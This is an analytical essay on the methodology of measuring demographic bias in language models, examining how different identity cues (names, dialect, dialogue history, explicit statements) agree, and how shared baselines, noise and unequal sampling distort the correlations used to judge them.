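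Two other common measures of similarity can give different results. Cosine similarity works like Pearson's correlation but does not subtract the averages first, so it reflects whether two cues shift the answers in opposite directions on average. Spearman's correlation replaces each number with its rank, which stops a few prompts with huge shifts from dominating the result. Such shifts could easily occur with salaries, where a single odd answer can be off by tens of thousands of dollars. For Black names and AAVE in the example, cosine similarity is about −0.05 and Spearman's correlation is 0.40. With only four prompts, the three measures can differ this much by chance, but they also measure different things, and all three should support a claim that two cues are interchangeable.

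### Averaging across models

Each model gives its own correlation for each pair of cues, and Tonneau and colleagues combined them using Fisher's z transformation. This converts a correlation r into

z = ½ ln( (1 + r) / (1 − r) )

They averaged the z values and converted the result back into a correlation. Correlations can't exceed 1, so estimates of a high correlation bunch up just below that limit. Converting correlations to z values stretches that end of the scale and makes the uncertainty of an estimate depend almost entirely on the number of prompts.

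Averaging z values also gives more weight to high correlations. Suppose three models have correlations of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.30. Their z values are 1.83, 1.10 and 0.31, which average 1.08, or 0.79 when converted back to a correlation. The ordinary average is 0.68. A reader could not tell from either average that one of the models responds to the two cues in largely different ways. Tonneau and colleagues report their main correlations as averages over models and tasks, so all of the figures below could hide similar differences.

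### How well cues for the same group agree

| Cue type | Same group, different source of the same cue type | Same group, other cue types | Black and White users, same cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.99 | 0.84 with explicit statements | 0.99 |
| Dialogue history | 0.92 | about 0.7 | 0.99 |
| Explicit statements | one source only | 0.84 with names | 0.89 |
| AAVE | one source only | 0.49 | no White counterpart |

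The three name lists correlate with one another at about 0.99. This agreement is close to the reliability end of Campbell and Fiske's continuum from reliability to validity, because two lists of names are about as similar as two methods can be. Still, a researcher who chose the list with Jamarius would have found the same pattern of shifts as one who chose the list with Roosevelt, so the choice between published name lists hardly matters for this purpose.

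However, Black names and White names also correlate at about 0.99, so the 0.99 correlation between the lists is not evidence that they capture how a model responds to Black users. Most of what the lists share is common to all the name prompts rather than specific to the names of one race.

The two dialogue datasets, CAD and PRISM, correlate at 0.92. They differ in how people were recruited into conversation and in whether topics match across groups, so some loss of agreement is natural. More surprisingly, the conversations of Black and White users within a dataset correlate at about 0.99, even though different groups' PRISM conversations can be about completely different things. Switching from CAD to PRISM therefore changes the pattern of answers more than switching from White to Black users does. Each average covers many conversations, so the peculiarities of any one mostly cancel out.

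Agreement is lower across cue types than within them. Names and explicit statements correlate at about 0.84 and are the most similar in format, since both are one-line memory notes placed before an unaltered question. Dialogue histories correlate with other cue types at about 0.7. AAVE has the lowest correlation with the other cue types, at about 0.49. Noise explains some of this, because each AAVE average uses at most three answers, but AAVE is also the only cue that changes the wording of the question.

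Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. This share is about 71% for names and explicit statements, about half for dialogue history and the other types, and about 24% for AAVE. The name lists agree closely enough to meet Cronbach and Meehl's standard for using one measure in place of another. Researchers who used names could not claim that AAVE would give the same results.

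### The results against the 1959 criteria

Campbell and Fiske's first criterion requires measures of the same trait by different methods to correlate above zero and by a worthwhile amount. All of the cue types easily pass the statistical part. If the 4,440 healthcare prompts were independent, any correlation above about 0.03 would be significant. They are not independent, since they ask about 185 symptoms in 24 ways, but even with 185 independent prompts the threshold would be about 0.14. Whether 0.49 is a worthwhile amount depends on the use. It is respectable compared with the personality research that Campbell and Fiske collected, where methods often agreed much less, but far too low to support the claim that cues are interchangeable.

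The results do not meet the third criterion, that measures of the same trait should agree more than measures of different traits that share a method. Measures of Black and White users that share a cue type correlate at about 0.98 on average, while measures of the same group that use different cue types correlate at about 0.66. AAVE contributes only to the second average. Leaving it out would raise that average to between 0.7 and 0.84, so the results would still not meet the criterion.

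Names and explicit statements come closest to passing the test. They correlate at 0.84, a little below the 0.89 between Black and White users when an explicit statement gives their race, but well below the 0.99 when names signal it. Explicit statements are the only cue in the study that noticeably separates the two groups, as one would expect if models often fail to infer a user's race from a name or a conversation.

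The second criterion compares same-group correlations with correlations between measures that share neither group nor cue type, such as White users signalled by name and Black users signalled by conversation. Tonneau and colleagues give no average for these, but the other correlations constrain it. For any three variables a, b and c measured on the same prompts, the correlation between b and c must lie in the range

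r_ab · r_ac ± sqrt( (1 − r_ab²)(1 − r_ac²) )

When two groups produce nearly the same deviation vector, anything that correlates with one has to correlate with the other. Suppose that in some model and task, Black names correlate at 0.99 with White names and at 0.7 with the conversations of Black users. The correlation between White names and those conversations must then be between 0.59 and 0.79. The criterion requires it to be below 0.7, so names and dialogue history could pass by at most about 0.11, and they could also fail.

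Tonneau and colleagues analysed race and gender separately, with two groups in each analysis. The fourth criterion, about the pattern of correlations among traits, doesn't apply when there are only two groups. Combining race and gender would give four groups and therefore six pairs, enough for a rough comparison of patterns.

They interpret the results as showing that how identity is cued affects model behaviour more than which group is cued. This is right about the pattern of changes across prompts, but it does not follow that the groups receive equal treatment, because a constant difference between groups does not affect Pearson's correlation. If a model suggested $400 less to Black users than to White users on every salary prompt, the two deviation vectors would still correlate perfectly.

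This helps to explain how the results can coexist with those of Kearney and colleagues, who found many racial differences using conversations from PRISM. They tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. In some areas of advice, the answers to more than half of the questions differed significantly between Black and White users or between women and men. But Kearney and colleagues could detect very small differences, because they had 8,011 conversations and read the probability of "Yes" directly from the model, which is more precise than sampling a few answers. The largest average salary gap between any group and its reference group was just over $400. A consistent gap of that size could hardly show up in a correlation between deviation vectors.

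### Gender

For gender, Tonneau and colleagues compared men with men and women with women across cue types, then men with women within each cue. They describe the results as similar to those for race, with close agreement between cues of the same type, less agreement between cues of different types, and weak separation between men and women.

The gender comparison leaves out AAVE, which is a cue for race only. All the remaining cue types signal both groups, so the matrix has no missing cells, which is an advantage over the race comparison. However, the lowest correlations among the race cues have no equivalent for gender, and "similar" applies only to names, conversations and explicit statements.

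Tonneau and colleagues acknowledge that the name and dialogue cues for gender come from Black and White men and women, so a gender effect may partly be an effect of particular combinations of race and gender. The data don't support conclusions about women in general, and they don't include non-binary users.

### A concurrent comparison of cues

Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) ran a similar study at the same time, *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*. They compared six types of cue for race, gender and age in seven models. Four were names or explicit statements, each placed in either the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) or the user's message. The other two were earlier conversations, written by either people or language models. The study used 1,666 questions, including some from Kearney and colleagues, and collected about 10.5 million answers.

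Weeber and colleagues report that cues are "overall highly correlated", which seems to contradict Tonneau and colleagues' findings. Much of the difference probably arises because Weeber and colleagues computed Spearman correlations between the answers themselves, while Tonneau and colleagues correlated changes from the no-cue baseline. As the invented healthcare prompts show, answers can correlate almost perfectly even when the changes agree only moderately, because some questions get a "Yes" whatever the cue. Weeber and colleagues also did not test dialect, the cue with the lowest agreement in Tonneau and colleagues' study.

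Like Tonneau and colleagues, Weeber and colleagues found that the choice of cue can change the conclusion about differences between groups, despite the high correlations, and they warn against claims based on a single cue. They also found stronger differences between groups with highly explicit cues than with implicit ones, which fits with the lower correlation between Black and White users when Tonneau and colleagues stated race outright.

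### The change of wording between versions

In the January 2026 version of their study, *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity*, Tonneau and colleagues concluded what the title states. The revised version, *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, no longer draws that conclusion about the whole method. Its main text describes agreement between cues as "partial and heterogeneous" and the separation of Black from White users as "weak group differentiation". It still cites Campbell and Fiske, but calls the comparison of cues "analogous" to convergent evidence in measurement theory. An appendix keeps the older vocabulary in its heading, "Analysis of threats to construct validity".

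Correlations of 0.49 to 0.84 show directly that cues for one group are not interchangeable, at least for these models and questions. Concluding that demographic probing lacks construct validity requires three further assumptions: that there is a single response to a user's race for the cues to capture, that noise does not explain the disagreement between cues, and that a valid cue would have separated the groups. The revised version differs on the first assumption, saying that a model's response to race or gender depends on the signal, so there may be no single quantity for a better instrument to measure.

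## How a shared baseline and uneven sampling distort the correlations

Random noise usually weakens correlations, but in the comparison of race cues it can also strengthen them. Tonneau and colleagues subtracted the same no-cue answers from the answers for every cue, so any noise in the no-cue answers ends up in every deviation vector. Two vectors can therefore correlate strongly even if neither cue affects the model.

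### Agreement between cues that do nothing

Suppose a model answers "Yes" half the time to each of four questions, no matter what the prompt reveals about the user. A researcher collects one answer per question with no cue, 100 with Black names, 100 with White names and one in AAVE. The invented results are:

| Question | No cue (1 answer) | Black names (100) | White names (100) | AAVE (1 answer) |
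|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 52% | 48% | 0% |
| B | 0% | 47% | 51% | 0% |
| C | 0% | 50% | 53% | 100% |
| D | 100% | 49% | 50% | 100% |

The small departures from 50% in the name columns are due to chance, as is the correlation of −0.46 between the two columns. Subtracting the no-cue column gives (−48, +47, +50, −51) for Black names and (−52, +51, +53, −50) for White names. These differences correlate above 0.99 because nearly all the variation in both comes from the no-cue answers. The same subtraction gives (−100, 0, +100, 0) for AAVE, which correlates with Black names at 0.71. This correlation is lower only because each AAVE value comes from a single answer, which is as noisy as a single no-cue answer.

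When the baseline is a single yes-or-no answer, deviations on the same question cannot have opposite signs. If the model happened to answer "Yes" without a cue, no cue can make "Yes" more frequent, so every deviation on that question is negative or zero. GPT-5.2 gave one answer per prompt, so this applied to all of its healthcare and legal questions.

The general result takes a few lines. Let a model's answers to a prompt vary randomly with variance σ². The researcher averages k baseline answers and, for a cue with m variants (such as m names), k answers per variant, or km in all. If the cue does nothing, a deviation is just the error in the cue's average minus the error in the baseline's average, so

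variance of a deviation = σ²/k + σ²/(km) = (σ²/k)(1 + 1/m)

Two cues with m₁ and m₂ variants have separate errors of their own. They have only the baseline's error in common, so their covariance is σ²/k. Dividing this by the two standard deviations gives

expected correlation with no effect = 1 / sqrt( (1 + 1/m₁)(1 + 1/m₂) )

The noise σ² and the number of answers k both cancel. (If some prompts are noisier than others, the average variance replaces σ² and cancels too.) Adding prompts doesn't help either, since a larger sample only brings the correlation closer to this value. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) describes a similar problem in comparisons of neural recordings. Two responses from the same trial have related errors, and the paper shows that the resulting bias stays the same however many stimuli or neurons a researcher adds.

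The formula above follows from a result in Dunnett (1955), *A Multiple Comparison Procedure for Comparing Several Treatments with a Control*. An earlier author had treated comparisons of several treatments with one control as independent, but Dunnett pointed out that they are correlated because they all use the same control average, and he gave the correlation between them. Substituting k control observations and km observations per treatment into his expression gives the formula.

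With equal numbers of observations, two treatments' differences from a shared control have a correlation of 1/2. *Dunnett's and Tukey's procedures under mixed model covariance structures* (Ivanchenko and Yamnenko, 2026) shows that the correlation remains 1/2 when subjects differ in their general levels, as long as each subject receives the control and every treatment once, because the subtraction removes those levels. Here, prompts correspond to subjects. Subtracting the baseline removes each prompt's general level but adds the baseline's noise to every vector.

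Real effects change the result. Write v for the baseline's noise variance σ²/k, s₁² and s₂² for the variances of the two cues' real shifts across prompts, and ρ for the correlation between those shifts. Then

expected correlation = (ρs₁s₂ + v) / sqrt( (s₁² + v(1 + 1/m₁)) (s₂² + v(1 + 1/m₂)) )

The noise matters less as the real shifts grow, and a larger k helps here because it shrinks v. But unequal numbers of variants still distort the comparison. If all cues have the same real effect (ρ = 1), with a variance equal to v, two lists of 100 names would correlate at 0.995, while a list of 100 names and a single AAVE version would correlate at 0.81. AAVE would seem to measure something different from the names even though its real effect is the same.

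### What the formula gives for the published design

Each name list has 100 names per race, and each dialogue dataset has 100 conversations per race. There are 11 explicit statements for Black users, 8 for White users, and one AAVE version of each prompt.

| Comparison | Expected with no effect | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Two name lists, same race | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Black and White names, same list | 0.99 | 0.99 |
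| Black and White users' conversations, same dataset | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Black and White explicit statements | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| The two dialogue datasets, same race | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Names and Black explicit statements | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Names and dialogue history | 0.99 | about 0.7 (dialogue history's average with other cue types) |
| Names and AAVE | 0.70 | about 0.49 (AAVE's average with all other cue types) |

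In the first four rows, the observed correlation is within 0.01 of what cues with no effect would produce. These correlations therefore can't show that the name lists give consistent evidence of how a model treats Black users, or that Black and White names change its answers in the same way. The cues may still have had an effect, since two name lists with identical real effects would also correlate at 0.99 or more.

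The drop from 0.99 for names to 0.89 for explicit statements could come entirely from averaging over fewer answers. The formula gives 0.90 for 11 and 8 statements that have no effect, so the lower correlation may not show that models separate Black from White users more when a prompt states their race.

The last four rows are more informative. Each average uses thousands of prompts, so chance alone would rarely lower a correlation from 0.95 to 0.84, let alone from 0.99 to 0.7. These cues must therefore change the answers in ways that the other cues don't. By this reasoning, the evidence for a cue-specific effect is strongest for dialogue history. AAVE has the lowest correlation, but about 0.3 of its distance from 1 would be there even if the dialect had no effect, because AAVE contributes only one version of each prompt.

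The positive correlations prove little about convergence, because a shared baseline and modest real shifts from the other cues could produce them even if names had no effect on any prompt. Names would still correlate with explicit statements at 0.84 if the real shifts from explicit statements had a variance of 0.31v. They would correlate with dialogue history at 0.7 if its real shifts had a variance of about 1.0v, and with AAVE at 0.49 if its real shifts had a variance of about 2.1v. Campbell and Fiske's first criterion compares such correlations with zero, but with a shared baseline they need to exceed a value between 0.68 and 0.99, depending on the pair of cues.

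These figures are calculated from the published design, not from the models' answers. The calculation assumes that the models gave as many answers to each no-cue prompt as to each variant of a cue, and that every answer was an independent draw. The published total of 14,801,000 prompts fits the first assumption, because it leaves room for exactly one no-cue version of each question. If Tonneau and colleagues had instead averaged ten times as many baseline answers, cues with no effect would correlate at 0.91 for two name lists and 0.29 for names and AAVE. The second assumption is harder to judge. The open models ran with seeds 0, 1 and 2 under every condition, and if the software reused the same random numbers for the same question under different cues, the errors would be related in further ways.

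### Why the published checks do not settle the matter

If the standard-English baseline is off by an amount that varies from prompt to prompt, the cues look alike because they all share that error. Tonneau and colleagues address the baseline in the limitations discussion of their revised study, which also includes several checks on the correlations. They argue that any effect of standard English is constant across cues and so leaves the within-group comparison unaffected. This would be right if the baseline were off by the same amount on every prompt, because Pearson's correlation ignores a constant.

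To check that the deviation vectors vary enough, Tonneau and colleagues report that the smallest standard deviation of any vector in the yes-or-no tasks is 0.14. They conclude that the correlations are based on quantities that really vary. But noise in the baseline could produce a standard deviation that large by itself. It does so if a model gives one answer per prompt and answers "Yes" 98% of the time, or if it gives three answers per prompt and answers "Yes" about 94% of the time.

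Tonneau and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 five times on each of 150 prompts per task and cue condition. The average answer for a condition varied between runs with a standard deviation of up to 0.013 for healthcare, 0.021 for legal advice and $676 for salaries. They point out that this is between 5 and 18 times smaller than the range of averages across cues, so randomness can't explain why the cues' average outcomes differ. That is a good argument about averages over 150 prompts, but the deviation vectors contain one entry per prompt. Multiplying the standard deviations by the square root of 150 gives the noise in a single answer, about 0.16, 0.26 and $8,300 in the noisiest conditions. In healthcare and legal advice, this is at least as large as the minimum spread of 0.14.

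Replacing Pearson's correlation with another similarity measure changes little. Similarity within a cue type is 0.99 with Pearson's correlation, 0.96 with Spearman's and 0.97 with cosine similarity, and across cue types it is 0.62, 0.60 and 0.54, respectively. All three measures use the same vectors, with the same baseline errors. For cues with no effect, cosine similarity has the same expected value as Pearson's correlation.

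The comparison of random seeds has a similar weakness. Tonneau and colleagues recomputed everything for each seed and found that correlations within a cue type averaged 0.974 for LLaMA-3.1 and 0.988 for OLMo2, with standard deviations across seeds of 0.003 and 0.002. Each seed has its own baseline answers, but all the cues within a seed share them. The formula gives 0.99 for these pairs whichever seed supplies the answers, so the correlations would be high and stable with or without real agreement.

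Besides noise, a shared baseline can add a systematic difference to every comparison. *Diversity by Design* (2025) examines models that predict how switching genes on or off changes a cell. Researchers often score these models by correlating predicted and observed differences from untreated cells. *Diversity by Design* found that a model could score well by always predicting the average change across all treatments, because untreated cells differed systematically from all treated ones. The no-cue prompts could differ from cued prompts in the same way. Names and explicit statements both add a memory note, and if the presence of any note makes a model more cautious on some questions, that change will appear in every vector. Collecting more baseline answers would not remove it, but using a baseline with a neutral memory note would at least remove it from the comparison between names and explicit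 statements.

### Trials that share a control group

Medical researchers meet this problem when they combine trials in a meta-analysis. A review of trials published in December 2000 found that a quarter had more than two groups, so two treatments are often compared with the same control group. Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, tells reviewers in its handbook never to enter such comparisons as if they were separate. Doing so counts the control patients twice and ignores the correlation between the two estimated effects.

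Axon, Dwan and Richardson (2023) give a made-up example in *Multiarm studies and how to handle them in a meta‐analysis*. In a trial of dietary advice, 21 of 49 people lost weight after face-to-face advice, 15 of 47 after online advice and 10 of 52 with no advice. Face-to-face advice raised the rate of weight loss by a factor of about 2.2, and online advice by about 1.7. If by chance only 5 people in the no-advice group had lost weight, both factors would double, and a reader who took them for independent results would think each one supported the other.

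Cochrane usually advises merging the treatment groups into one, but then no one can check whether the treatments agree. Another option is to split the control group between the comparisons. In the dietary example, each kind of advice would be compared with a control group of 26 people with 5 successes. Cochrane warns that this solves only part of the problem because the comparisons remain correlated. They remain correlated because reviewers who work from published totals can only divide them evenly, which gives both halves the same success rate.

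Someone with the individual results can do better by putting different people in each half. *Adding new experimental arms to randomised clinical trials* (2019) gives the correlation between two comparisons that share only some of their controls. With groups of equal size, the correlation is 1/2 if the comparisons share all their controls, 1/4 if they share half, and zero if they share none. A researcher studying language models has every individual answer and can easily collect more, so they can remove this correlation completely by using separate baseline answers for each comparison.

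### Unequal numbers of answers

Sharing a baseline raises correlations, while averaging over few answers lowers them, and the number of answers per average differs greatly between cue types. The noise variance is 1.01v for a name vector, about 1.09v for Black explicit statements and 2v for AAVE. AAVE would therefore correlate less with everything else even if each cue had a separate baseline. If the real shifts for every cue had variance v, the reliability would be about 0.50 for names and 0.33 for AAVE. With identical real effects, two name lists would then be expected to correlate at about 0.50, and names and AAVE at only 0.41.

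About 99% of the noise in a name vector comes from the baseline. Testing more names would barely reduce it, but a second baseline answer per prompt would nearly halve it. For a fixed total number of observations, the differences between p treatments and a control are most precise when the control gets √p times as many observations as each treatment. With seven cue sources, that means between two and three times as many baseline answers as answers per source. The actual study instead had 200 named prompts from each list for every no-cue prompt.

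Weeber and colleagues avoided the imbalance by using five variants of every cue and collecting three answers to each, so each average uses 15 answers. But they tested each correlation between cues against 1, assuming that interchangeable cues should produce the same results. Noise alone can produce a significant result on this test, so interpreting one depends on how reliable averages of 15 answers are.

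Besides having fewer answers, the AAVE prompts contain only one translation of each phrase. Tonneau and colleagues translated 546 components, such as a symptom with its duration, and reused each one in every prompt that contained it. A native speaker checked all of them and corrected two, so the translations are probably sound. But if a model reacts oddly to the spelling "bruizin'", it will do so in all 24 prompts about that symptom, and collecting more answers to the same wording won't average this out. Different speakers would have phrased the symptom differently, providing the kind of variety that the name lists get from their 100 names.

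Large averages hide something too. A user has one name, and the near-perfect agreement between lists applies to averages over 100 of them. The Spearman–Brown formula relates the reliability of one measurement, ρ₁, to the reliability of an average of K:

ρ_K = Kρ₁ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ₁)

An average of 100 names can have a reliability of 0.99 even when a single name has a reliability of about 0.50. If half the names on a list made a model ten points more likely to recommend a doctor and the other half made it ten points less likely, the average would show no effect. A study that used two or three names could therefore reach a different conclusion from one that used a full list, even though the lists give similar averages.

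### Related prompts and answers with no room to move

The 4,440 healthcare prompts cover only 185 symptoms. A cue that makes a model treat tremors as more serious will probably do so however the user asks about seeing a doctor. If the shifts for prompts about the same symptom correlate at 0.2, the 4,440 prompts carry roughly as much information as 790 independent ones. The 5,000 salary prompts come from 100 job profiles, and at the same correlation they would be equivalent to about 460. Treating every prompt as a separate observation therefore makes confidence intervals too narrow, although the clustering doesn't systematically raise or lower the correlations themselves. To get accurate intervals, a researcher can resample whole symptoms or job profiles instead of single prompts, along with the question wordings and cities shared across them.

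Prompts near 0% or 100% "Yes" cause a different distortion. In the repeated runs of GPT-5.2, the average rate of "Yes" answers in healthcare ranged from 72% to 92% depending on the cue, so many prompts must have been close to the ceiling. If a cue adds 0.5 to the log-odds of "Yes", ln(p / (1 − p)), on every prompt, a prompt at 50% rises by 12 points, one at 90% by about 4 points and one at 98% by less than 1 point. Any other cue that raises the log-odds uniformly will produce nearly the same pattern, because prompts near 50% change most whichever group the cue signals. If one cue raises the log-odds and another lowers them, their patterns will be close to opposite.

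Measuring shifts in log-odds removes this pattern, but log-odds are infinite when all the answers to a prompt are the same, which happens very often with only one to three answers. With open models, researchers can avoid this by reading the probability of "Yes" directly, as Kearney and colleagues did. This also eliminates the random noise in the baseline, and with it most of the problem described above. Researchers still need repeated answers for salaries and for closed models that don't reveal their probabilities.

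### Repairs

The most direct fix is to draw separate baseline answers for each deviation vector. The comparison of races involves 13 vectors: six for names, four for dialogue history, two for explicit statements and one for AAVE. One no-cue answer per prompt for each vector would take 187,720 prompts, or about 1.3% of the 14.8 million in the study. Cues with no effect would then correlate at zero on average, so a positive correlation would be evidence of a real effect. Subtracting one group's answers from another's within the same cue type also removes the baseline, but this measures differences between groups.

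Each of the two open models answered every prompt with three seeds, so a researcher could use the existing answers to compute the name vector entirely from one seed and the AAVE vector entirely from another. Li and Ni (2026) recommend the same remedy in *Measured or Real?* for scores computed from trained models, taking the two scores from different training runs to avoid correlated errors. They correlated two measures of how hard a training image is and found that the errors in the two scores correlated at 0.28 when both came from the same run. In their simulations, an error correlation of 0.3 raised the estimate by 0.15.

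The same data allow a placebo test. A researcher could treat the no-cue answers from one seed as a placebo cue, subtract the no-cue answers from another seed, and correlate the difference with a name vector that uses the same baseline. If names have little effect, this correlation should be about 0.70. A real cue provides evidence of convergence only to the extent that its correlation with names exceeds that of a placebo cue with the same number of answers.

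Equal numbers of answers would make the cue types comparable. Names can be matched to AAVE by picking one name at random for each prompt, repeating this many times and averaging the correlations. Each draw discards the answers for the other names, but the average shows how much of AAVE's low correlation comes from having only one version. Collecting several AAVE translations of each prompt would be better, because AAVE would then have multiple versions like the other cues.

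Each cue then needs its own reliability estimate. A researcher can divide a cue's answers into two halves, compute a deviation vector from each, correlate the two vectors, and apply the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate the reliability of the full set. A correlation of 0.60 between halves implies a full-set reliability of 0.75. The baseline answers must also be divided, with a separate half for each vector. Splitting 100 names into two sets of 50 and subtracting the same baseline from both would give a correlation of 0.98 even if the names had no effect, making a useless measurement appear almost perfectly reliable.

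Sound reliability estimates let us correct the correlations between cues for noise, but only if the reliabilities are clearly above zero. When Li and Ni applied the usual correction to image difficulty scores averaged over two training runs, it produced impossible correlations, with absolute values above 1, for 70 of 100 image classes. They suggest correcting only if both reliabilities pass a significance test, and then dividing by the upper ends of their confidence intervals so that any error makes the correction too small rather than too large. If either measure fails the test, they report the uncorrected correlation and say so. A cue such as AAVE, with at most three answers per prompt, may well fail the test until someone collects more answers.

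## Whether weak separation between groups shows a bad cue or an even-handed model

Even without noise, a high correlation between a model's answers to Black and White users would be hard to interpret. Campbell and Fiske compared distinct traits. One of their trainee psychologists could be both assertive and gloomy, so a method that ranks everyone the same way on assertiveness and cheerfulness is probably flawed.

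Their classic case of failure was a test of social intelligence that the psychologist R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its subtests correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, but at 0.29 to 0.40 with subtests of general mental alertness that used a different kind of task. These correlations were damaging because a test of social intelligence is useful only if it measures something other than alertness. Similarly, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* required low correlations only between traits that theory treats as unrelated.

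Black and White are two values of one attribute, and no theory requires a model to answer the two groups differently. Tonneau and colleagues chose their prompts so that the right answer is the same whoever asks. On such prompts, the best outcome for users fails the discriminant criterion. Campbell and Fiske warned that correlations involving a trait drop when the people in the sample barely differ on it. Using only prompts where groups should get the same answer restricts the range of group differences in much the same way.

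### Two models with the same correlation

Suppose two models change their answers to four healthcare prompts by +10, +2, +6 and −2 percentage points when a memory note gives the user's name. Model A infers race correctly from every name but gives Black and White users the same advice. Model B cannot tell which names are typically Black. With enough answers to average out the noise, each model's deviation vector is the same for Black and White names, so the correlation between the groups is 1 for both models.

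If names and dialogue histories for the same group correlate at 0.7, both models fail the third criterion, because 0.7 is less than 1. But names are an excellent cue for Model A, which has no bias, and a useless one for Model B.

Suppose Model C changes its answers by +10, +2, +6 and −2 points for White names and by +2, +10, −2 and +6 for Black names. The correlation between the groups is −0.6, so names pass the criterion. Names can pass only if the model treats the groups differently, by an amount that varies between prompts. A low correlation therefore shows that something in the cue affects the model's answers differently for the two groups, but a high one could come from either an ineffective cue or an unbiased model.

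### What the comparison still shows

Tonneau and colleagues can reply that their conclusion rests on the correlation between groups within a cue type (0.98) being higher than the correlation between cue types for the same group (0.66). Shared baseline noise inflates the 0.98, but the argument is sound in principle and doesn't depend on whether the model is fair. If White names change a model's advice in the same way as Black names, the change is not personalization to Black users.

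The size of the correlation is less informative, because it depends on how much the cue affects everyone. Let m be the average of the two groups' shifts on a prompt and d the gap between them, so that the shifts are m + d/2 and m − d/2. If m and d are unrelated across prompts and have variances M and D, the correlation without noise is

r = (M − D/4) / (M + D/4)

If m has a standard deviation of 10 points and d has one of 2 points, the correlation is 99/101, or 0.98. If the standard deviation of m is 5 points and that of d is still 2, the correlation is 24/26, or 0.92. A long earlier conversation could therefore seem to separate groups less than a short memory note does, even if the gap between groups is just as large.

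### Checking whether the model registered the group

One way to tell Model A from Model B is to give the model the same prompts and ask it to infer the user's group. When Tonneau and colleagues did this for race, LLaMA-3.1 identified 99% of Black users when the prompt stated their race, but fewer than 15% with any other cue. The near-perfect correlation between Black and White names is therefore weak evidence that this model is fair. Explicit statements provide better evidence of even-handedness, because the model clearly has the information and the correlation between groups, which averages 0.89 over all three models, is about what we would expect if responses to the groups differed only by noise. However, the correlation would not reveal a constant gap between groups.

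A model's answer to a direct question about race may not reflect what influences its advice. It might also give biased responses to a cue without treating it as racial. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) tested a base model and an aligned version, which had been trained further to behave well, on associations between the words "black" and "white" and negative concepts. An unbiased model would pick "black" for the negative concepts half the time. The base model did so 64.1% of the time and the aligned model 91.4%, even though alignment had reduced explicit bias. Aligned models showed less of this bias when the prompts contained racial names. The paper attributes the bias to aligned models treating the ambiguous words as colours, in which case training against racial bias would not help.

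### Control questions whose answers should differ

Another way to tell the models apart is to add questions where the right answer depends on the group. Most bias tests have none. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks and found that 32 treated ignoring group differences as the ideal. They built eight benchmarks with 16,000 questions, half of which require the model to distinguish between groups. One question asks which headpiece a clothing store with a no-headwear rule might forbid a job applicant to wear. The answer is a baseball cap, not a hijab, because US law requires employers to accommodate religious practice.

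GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b, both released in 2024, scored at least 0.95 on existing fairness benchmarks but seldom above 0.75 on the new ones, where random guessing scores 0.33. Telling models to be unbiased usually made them worse at recognising real differences. One model correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, then changed its answer to "neither" when told to be fair.

These questions name the groups, so they don't test whether a model picks up a cue about the user. To test that, a researcher could put the group in the cue and leave it out of the question. For example, a user with a typically male or female name could ask, "If the United States brought back the draft, could I be called up under current law?" The law applies only to men, so different answers would show that the model can infer gender from a name and use it. If the same model gave men and women the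 same medical advice, even-handedness would be a reasonable explanation.

Race is harder to test because few everyday questions have different correct answers for Black and White users. "Are people of my race underrepresented among college teachers?" is one, but it explicitly prompts the model to infer the user's race. A correct answer would not show that the model infers race when a user asks about a headache.

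A wrong answer also does not prove that the model missed the cue. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* that models can often recognise group differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is a simpler rule. They had ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, first decide whether group membership should matter and then answer the question. In 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark, this method was the best of the five they compared at recognising when groups should be treated differently. However, giving a model the correct first decision did not always improve its final answer.

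Using both checks narrows down the explanations for a high correlation between groups:

| Infers the group when asked | Answers control questions differently | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model can use the cue and is probably even-handed on the main task |
| Yes | No | The model may apply equal treatment everywhere, even where it is wrong |
| No | Yes | The direct question underestimates what the model picks up |
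| No | No | The cue is probably ineffective |

### A résumé audit with known right answers

A hiring study shows that a test of equal treatment can mislead without a control. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) collected 186 job descriptions, used language models to extract the qualifications, and generated a résumé that exactly met each job's requirements. They removed one to three required qualifications to create a weaker candidate, or added one to three preferred ones to create a stronger one. They also made pairs with equal qualifications but different wording, and added names or awards that signalled different races or genders.

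The screening models could choose either candidate or abstain. The right decision was to choose the stronger candidate in an unequal pair and to abstain on an equal one. For software engineering jobs, three of the nine models did this at the following rates:

| Model | Chose the stronger candidate | Abstained on equal pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 96% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 37% |
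| GPT-5 | 94% | 98% |

Llama 3.3 70B looks almost as good as GPT-5 if we consider only the equal pairs. But it also abstained on 26% of the unequal pairs, so some of its apparent fairness may come from a general tendency to abstain. Gemma 3 12B picks out the better-qualified candidate in unequal pairs, but it often picks a winner in equal pairs too.

Castleman and colleagues use "discriminant validity" to describe a model abstaining when two résumés are equal, because this shows that irrelevant information such as race does not affect its decision. Tonneau and colleagues used the term in nearly the opposite sense in January 2026, when they looked for different responses to different groups. A perfectly even-handed model would pass the first test and fail the second.

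The unequal pairs show that a model responds to qualifications, but they don't show that it detects the applicant's race or gender. Other results suggest that the models did detect the group when an award or organisation named it. They generally abstained less often on equal pairs with these explicit signals than on pairs with names. They also wrongly favoured White men in 14% of cases, and the other groups in 24% on average.

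### A matrix of race and gender contrasts

A matrix closer to the original would use differences between groups as the traits. The race contrast is a model's average answer to Black users minus its average answer to White users on the same prompt, and the gender contrast is the average for women minus the average for men. Campbell and Fiske recommended including traits that researchers expect to be independent. These two are reasonable candidates because a prompt with a large race gap need not have a large gender gap.

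No published study seems to have built this matrix. Desai and colleagues, for example, compared how benchmarks rank models, not how one model's gaps between groups vary across prompts.

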